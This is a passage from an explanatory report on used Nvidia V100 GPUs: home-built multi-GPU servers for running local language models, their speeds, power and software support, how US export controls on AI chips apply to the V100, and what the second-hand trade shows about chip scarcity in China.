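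Molnar got 32 tokens per second from two GPUs with 32 GB of memory in total, running a model too large for either one alone. The model can also predict several tokens ahead and then check them together, a method called multi-token prediction. Molnar hopes this will raise the speed to 50 or 60 tokens per second on predictable text such as code.

### Machines with several V100s

In October and November 2026, the trade press reported on several home-built machines with three or more V100s. The speeds in this table appear to be for one request at a time.

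| Machine | Model and precision | Generation, tokens/s | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bray, three 16 GB | Qwen 3.6 35B, 8-bit | 72.7–100.8 | $1,042, main parts only |
| JunYamog, four 32 GB | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4-bit | 100.6 | – |
| Lawyer, eight 32 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2-bit | 160–215 on code | About $4,800 for the GPU boards |
| Same, upgraded | Same, about 80% of the work at 4-bit | 150–180 on code | – |
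| Lawyer, twelve 32 GB | Same, all experts at 4-bit | Up to 184 on code | $9,450 |

Bray's $1,042 covers three GPUs at about $218 each, a motherboard, one processor and a power supply. It excludes storage, cooling and system memory, which was expensive in 2026. The photograph with Downing's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (2026) seems to show PCIe cards, so the build may not use adapters. The speeds should still apply to modules on adapters, since both use the same chip and memory.

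Bray compared the machine with a $5,399 Mac Studio, an Apple desktop with an M5 Max processor. The Mac was slightly faster at short contexts, with 105.5 tokens per second to the V100s' 100.8, but the V100s were 19% faster at 128,000 tokens. Three P100s, from the generation before the V100, reached 55.2 tokens per second at short contexts. The V100s did poorly with the 27B model, which uses all its weights for every token. Their speed fell from 24.3 tokens per second to 14.2 at the longest context.

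The hardware blogger JunYamog connected four modules through an NVLink board and compared them with two DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, and an Apple M5 Ultra. 快科技's *9年前老卡依旧能打！大神魔改四路Tesla V100* (2026) reports that the V100s processed long prompts at 4,098 tokens per second, 40% faster than the two Sparks together. They generated text 121% faster than the Sparks and more than twice as fast as the M5 Ultra, which generated 44.5 tokens per second. JunYamog thinks poorly optimised software explains much of the M5 Ultra's lower speed. The V100 machine is bulky and uses a lot of power.

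The rest of the computer can be modest because the GPUs do nearly all the computation. The hobbyist who spent $3,500 on a machine with four V100s attached them to a Lenovo mini PC.

### The lawyer's server

The South Carolina lawyer built the most ambitious of these machines to keep case files in the office. It runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 748 billion parameters and takes up 510 GB as released, according to Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026). Eight 32 GB modules hold 256 GB, so the lawyer began with 2-bit weights. The server runs at up to 215 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs*. The lawyer estimates that 50 to 60% of the firm's AI work no longer needs a frontier model. The server handles contexts of up to 524,000 tokens and fills all its GPU memory, according to PC Format's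 *Prawnik zbudował prywatny serwer AI z ośmioma procesorami graficznymi Nvidia V100* (2026).

Within a week, the lawyer had moved about 80% of the work to 4-bit weights and added 1 TB of ordinary memory and an RTX 3090. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server to run 80% of DeepSeek V4.1* reports that code generation slowed only from 160–215 tokens per second to 150–180. Doubling the size of most of the weights should have slowed generation much more if memory speed were the main limit, so fixed overhead probably dominates here as well. Legal prose, the relevant measure for a law firm, ran at 86 to 106 tokens per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Brutális AI-szervert épített egy amerikai ügyvéd* (2026). The server may be using multi-token prediction, which would speed up code more because code is more predictable than prose.

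Four more modules then made room for every expert at 4 bits. IT之家's *12 张二手英伟达 V100* (2026) describes the twelve GPUs as three groups of four. The four GPUs in a group work on each layer together, while the three groups handle successive parts of the model. A single request therefore uses one group at a time, so the extra modules add memory but little speed. This fits the small rise in top speed on code, from 180 to 184. However, Downing reports that answers about long documents start in about half the time.

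The memory is still tight. The twelve modules have 384 GB, and 748 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 374 GB, before counting the scaling factors kept with them. The claim covers only the experts, so other parts of the model may be stored in the server's ordinary memory.

The lawyer says the machine generates code 15 to 45% faster than published results for four linked DGX Sparks, and costs about half as much as three Sparks. IT之家 notes that this comparison is for a single request. The ranking could be different on a server with many users.

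A single RTX 4090 may be a simpler way to run the same model. Axel Labs ran the model on one at its original precision, with most of the weights in the server's ordinary memory, and recorded 79 tokens per second while the model wrote code for a drawing. That is about half the speed of the lawyer's server on code. Axel Labs was demonstrating its own product, and the run needed 468 GiB of memory.

### Power and number formats

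The twelve-module server draws up to about 2,100 W, more than the 1,800 W a standard 15-amp American circuit can supply, and is too loud for an ordinary office. Even the eight-module version ran on two office circuits.

Sudden changes in power draw can crash a machine well below its power supply's rated limit. andrewleech's two-module machine kept restarting at 140 to 150 W because both GPUs went from idle to full load at the same moment and an older power supply couldn't respond fast enough. A good 850 W unit fixed the problem. The lawyer also traced a series of crashes to a bad power supply, and the first version of that server had burnt a power connector.

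The V100 also lacks hardware for the number formats that newer models use. Developers often release models in bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values than the V100's 16-bit format, or in the 8-bit format FP8. Software can convert the weights, but a few values may fall outside the V100's range, and someone has to write and test the conversion. The lawyer's 4-bit weights take up less memory and are faster to read, but the V100 has to convert them too, expanding them to 16 bits before it can multiply them, so they don't speed up the arithmetic.

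### Shrinking software support

Many programs are dropping support for the V100's architecture, which they identify as sm_70. Nvidia removed it from version 13 of CUDA, the software layer that AI programs use to run on its GPUs. The effect is clearest in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users. The manual for vLLM 0.6.1 listed the V100 first among the supported GPUs. By default, version 0.20 uses CUDA 13 and version 2.11 of PyTorch, the library that most AI programs build on, according to *vLLM 0.20 Arrives with DeepSeek V4 Support* by Old Zhang's AI Learning.

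In the forum thread *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a V100 owner reports that installing vLLM 0.20 failed even with the older CUDA 12.6. The advice in reply, to stay on version 0.18 or earlier, comes from the forum's automated assistant, so the exact cut-off is less certain than the failed installation.

Drivers are a smaller problem for now. Molnar wrote that Nvidia dropped the V100 from driver branch 560 onward, and so used an older driver with an older version of Linux. But Benchoff reports running a V100 on driver 575, so that cut-off looks too early. Most of the hobbyist builds use llama.cpp instead of vLLM. It is a free program that still runs current models on the V100.

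For people who want vLLM's features, the main alternative is 1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM*, a modified version written for the V100. The name matches the firm said to make four-module NVLink boards, which would have an obvious interest in keeping the GPU useful. The program restores several things:

- 4-bit versions of recent Qwen models, including a 122B model on four 32 GB modules
- a fast method for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, rewritten for the V100
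- contexts of 256,000 tokens and multi-token prediction
- the standard interface through which chat programs and agents connect to a model

The program's FP8 support is experimental. The recommended machine has four 32 GB modules, and two modules can run the 27B model, so the program is of little use to someone with a single 16 GB module. By default, it handles one request at a time, or up to four with the 27B model. The first request can take one to three minutes while the program finishes setting up.

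*GooseLLM*, by haohervchb, builds on 1Cat-vLLM and adds a different version of the attention code. Haru-neo's *qengine* is a separate program written for mining cards with the same Volta chip, and it should also run on a V100. Haru-neo tells owners of newer GPUs to use vLLM instead.

rapatel0, in *Ornith-1.0-35B-AWQ-asym*, calls 1Cat-vLLM's code the only working way to run 4-bit mixture-of-experts models on a V100. That is too broad, since andrewleech ran one in llama.cpp, but it may be true of vLLM and its relatives.

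1Cat-vLLM runs on CUDA 12.8, so CUDA 12.8 can still compile programs for the V100. vLLM 0.20 therefore fails because the PyTorch and vLLM developers chose not to build for the V100, and volunteers can get around that by building their own copies. They can't do the same with CUDA 13, because Nvidia's compiler no longer supports the chip. As new models and features come to require CUDA 13, someone will have to adapt each one to CUDA 12 by hand.

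## Do US export controls cover the V100, and what does the trade show about them?

The V100 appears to fall below every performance threshold in the US export rules for AI chips, so an ordinary sale to a buyer in China needs no US licence. Sales for military use or for very large supercomputers still need one. The trade in old V100s is weak evidence of a chip shortage in China. Prices of newer Nvidia chips, which the rules do cover, are much better evidence.

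### The two measures

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Each type of controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the one for AI chips is 3A090.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the tests in full. They use two numbers, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). It is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Datasheets already count each step as two operations, so the published figure can go straight into the formula. For the V100 SXM2:

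TPP = 125 × 16 = 2,000

A chip that handles several number formats counts at its best one. The V100's 32-bit and 64-bit modes score only about 500 each.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The V100's chip is very large, at 815 mm², so its density is about 2.45. A density test stops buyers from getting around a TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

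| Test | What it covers | Why the V100 falls outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 or more, and links to other chips of 600 GB/s or more | Scores 2,000, with about 330 GB/s |
| 3A090.a, first test | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP too low |
| 3A090.a, second test | TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| 3A090.b, first test | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, density from 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP too low |
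| 3A090.b, second test | TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Density too low |

The original rule covered only chips that were both fast and had fast links to other chips (BIS, 2022), so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links on its A100 and renaming it the A800. A year later, BIS replaced that test with the present two tiers (Federal Register, 2023).

The V100 isn't far outside the lower tier, 3A090.b. It would fall within it if it were 20% faster at the same size, or had an area under 625 mm² at the same speed. Nvidia's A30, which beat the V100 by 24 to 35% in the E2E Networks comparison, has a TPP of 2,640 and is in that tier. To send an A30 to China, an exporter needs a licence or must use an exception that involves notifying BIS first.

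The definition is somewhat ambiguous because TPP adds together all the processing units on a chip, and the V100 has two kinds. If its CUDA cores counted as well as its tensor cores, its TPP would be about 2,500 and the lower tier would cover it. Nvidia's sales of the H20 suggest that CUDA cores don't count. Nvidia designed that chip for China under the 2023 rule, with a TPP of 2,368 from its tensor cores alone. Adding the CUDA cores would have put it far over 2,400, but Nvidia sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one.

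That episode also shows that BIS can restrict a chip that passes the published tests. It could do the same to the V100, though there is no sign that it plans to.

### Changes in 2026

Two rules from 2026 changed the controls but left these thresholds the same. In January, BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also meet several conditions, including independent testing in the US.

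BIS (2026) says the November rule on remote access aims to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to items in 3A090 and its counterpart for computers, 4A090. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. None of the changes the firm lists would extend the controls to the V100.

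### The memory on the module

Since December 2024, 3A090 has also covered high-bandwidth memory, the type the V100 uses, when its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of the V100's four memory stacks delivers about 225 GB/s from roughly 92 mm², or about 2.4 GB/s per square millimetre, so a loose stack would probably need a licence.

The memory control does not cover the V100 because it exempts memory in the same package as a processor when the package's main function is processing. Its likely purpose is to keep Chinese chip designers from getting loose memory stacks to package with their own processors. The V100's stacks are of little use for that because they are hard to remove and reuse.

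### What still needs a licence

Chips below the 3A090 thresholds fall into broader classes. A V100 likely falls under 3A991 (electronic devices that stricter entries don't cover), 4A994 (computers and their parts) or 5A992 (mass-market products with encryption), and the manufacturer usually decides which applies. These classes mainly carry anti-terrorism controls, which don't require a licence for ordinary sales to China. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists stricter controls under 5A992 only for products that reach 3A090 performance.

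The buyer and the intended use can still trigger a licence requirement:

- **Listed companies.** BIS's Entity List names organisations that generally need a licence for any item under US export rules, however old or slow.
- **Military buyers and uses.** The item list in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* includes 3A991, 5A992 and the faster computers in 4A994. BIS added the first two and extended the rule to military users in China in 2020, according to Federal Register (2020). A separate list names some of these users, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, confirms that no licence exceptions apply to them.
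- **Supercomputers.** BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for chips in all three classes if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. Repairs count too, so a single spare V100 can need a licence.

BIS defines a supercomputer as a machine that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within a limited space. Reaching either threshold would take about 12,800 V100s, and the home-built machines described in the trade press have at most twelve.

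These rules can apply to a resale inside China as well as to a shipment into it, but only if the item is "subject to" US export rules. Such items generally include anything made in the US or shipped from there, and some foreign goods with US content or technology. The V100's processor was made in Taiwan, so whether a particular module is covered may depend on where it has been. BIS would have trouble learning about a sale between two people on Xianyu.

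Questions about US export controls hardly matter for most of the trade in this report, because many of the modules were already in China before the first AI chip controls. The documented foreign buyers are hobbyists and small firms taking modules out of China.

### Did BIS leave old chips out on purpose?

Probably. The thresholds sit just below the A100, the data-centre chip that followed the V100:

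| | V100 SXM2 | A100 SXM | H100 SXM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 16-bit peak, TFLOPS | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | About 15,800 |
| Chip area, mm² | 815 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.45 | 6.04 | 19.4 |
| NVLink, GB/s | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Maximum power, W | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Covered by 3A090 | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |

The A100 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by 4% and the 5.92 threshold by 2%, and its link speed is exactly the 600 GB/s in the 2022 rule, so BIS very likely had the A100 in mind. The lower tier that BIS added in 2023 covered weaker chips such as the A30 but not the V100. Keeping chips like the V100 under the military and supercomputer rules also fits with BIS regarding them as acceptable for ordinary buyers but not for everyone.

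Sellers offer similar adapter boards for some newer modules that 3A090 does cover. An adapter doesn't change a module's legal status, because the tests apply to the chip.

### Is the trade a sign of scarcity in China?

China has a shortage of the newest Nvidia chips, most clearly the B300, a current data-centre GPU usually sold in servers of eight. A B300 server cost ¥4 million around the end of 2025 and more than twice that by June, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on interviews with Chinese dealers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million in early November. By the end of that month, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira,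 2026).

Those figures imply a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. Dealers recalled a late-2025 price of ¥4 million, or about $560,000, so nearly all the premium seems to have appeared within a year. Black-market quotes are asking prices, though, and nobody knows how many servers sell at them.

Rents support the same conclusion, since a worldwide shortage would have pushed them up in both China and the US. Drawing on the South China Morning Post, 方 (2026) reported in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that B300 rents in China had risen almost 10% since mid-November, while US rents had fallen about 7% since October, to $7.19 an hour.

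Some of this demand has moved to older chips. A Shenzhen reseller told the newspaper that B300 servers had run out and that buyers who needed a server immediately had to take an H200, an H100 or even an A100. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that A100 server prices had already tripled by June, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Buyers were also converting gaming cards for AI work.

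The evidence that the V100 will be next is weak. A month after the report on A100 servers, Chinese sellers on eBay still offered 16 GB V100s for under $140. The 32 GB version became much more expensive, but the worldwide memory shortage can explain that.

The direction of trade is even stronger evidence that V100s are not scarce in China. Smugglers bring B300 servers into China because buyers there pay far more than Americans do, while dealers in China will ship single V100s to foreign buyers on eBay for a modest price. If Chinese companies badly wanted V100s, those dealers would have little reason to use eBay.

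Prices also suggest that the companies paying for B300s wouldn't accept V100s as a substitute. A server with eight B300s has about the same peak 16-bit speed as 144 V100s, which would cost about $130,000 even at November's high eBay price for 32 GB modules. A buyer who pays $3 million for the B300 server must want other things, such as far more memory on each GPU, fast links between GPUs and support for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

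The simplest explanation for the V100 trade is that old server parts are cheap. The lawyer in South Carolina can legally buy any GPU that Nvidia sells, so export controls can't explain the lawyer's choice of V100s. American YouTubers and hobbyists also chose them. The evidence for buyers in Britain is weaker, mainly listings priced in pounds, which show only that sellers hope to find customers there.

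This evidence overrepresents Americans who build unusual computers, because they make videos about them. A small company in Shenzhen that buys fifty modules probably doesn't tell anyone, so scarcity could account for part of the demand inside China. If scarcity became important, V100s should cost more in China than abroad, and sales to foreign buyers should eventually stop.

### How much could V100s add to large-scale AI?

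About eight V100s match one H100 in peak 16-bit speed, but together they draw 2,400 W, compared with the H100's 700 W. By that measure, the more than 27,000 V100s in the Summit supercomputer would equal about 3,400 H100s. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would take about 790,000 V100s to match.

Under the November rule, the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies counts as significant once it exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 6,000 V100s.

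A real training run makes the comparison more concrete. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours of GPU time on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links but the same peak speed at 16 bits. Converting by that speed gives:

2.788 million × 989 ÷ 125 ≈ 22 million V100-hours

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in the 8-bit format FP8, which the H800 runs twice as fast as 16-bit formats. The V100 gets no speed-up from FP8, so converting at the H800's 8-bit peak gives 44 million V100 hours. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, so its run would have taken about 57 days. Finishing in the same time would take roughly 16,000 to 32,000 V100s.

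The cost of electricity wouldn't rule this out. At full power, 22 million V100-hours would use 6.6 million kWh, which would cost about $660,000 at 10 cents per kWh. But the lower estimate is optimistic because it assumes that V100s would run as close to their peak speed as DeepSeek's GPUs did.

Memory is one obstacle to training V3 on V100s. V3 has 671 billion weights, and ordinary 16-bit training needs about 16 bytes for each, including the extra values that the training method keeps. The total, 10.7 TB, would fill 336 of the 32 GB modules or 671 of the 16 GB ones before any data from the training text is loaded. It would fit on 134 H800s. Splitting a model among more GPUs requires them to exchange more data.

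The links between machines are the bigger problem. DeepSeek's network gave each GPU about 50 GB/s to other servers, while Nvidia's own V100 server, the DGX-1, had four network ports for eight GPUs, or about 6 GB/s per GPU. A V100 cluster would have eight to sixteen times as many GPUs to coordinate, each with about an eighth of the network speed. Single modules on adapter boards would be worse because they lack NVLink and sit in separate PCs. The larger cluster would also break down more often, especially with parts that are at least five years old.

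V100s are more competitive at running models than at training them, because running a model depends more on memory bandwidth. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB/s, and four V100s together exceed that. A few thousand old modules could serve many people using modest models, but they would add little to the training of a leading model.
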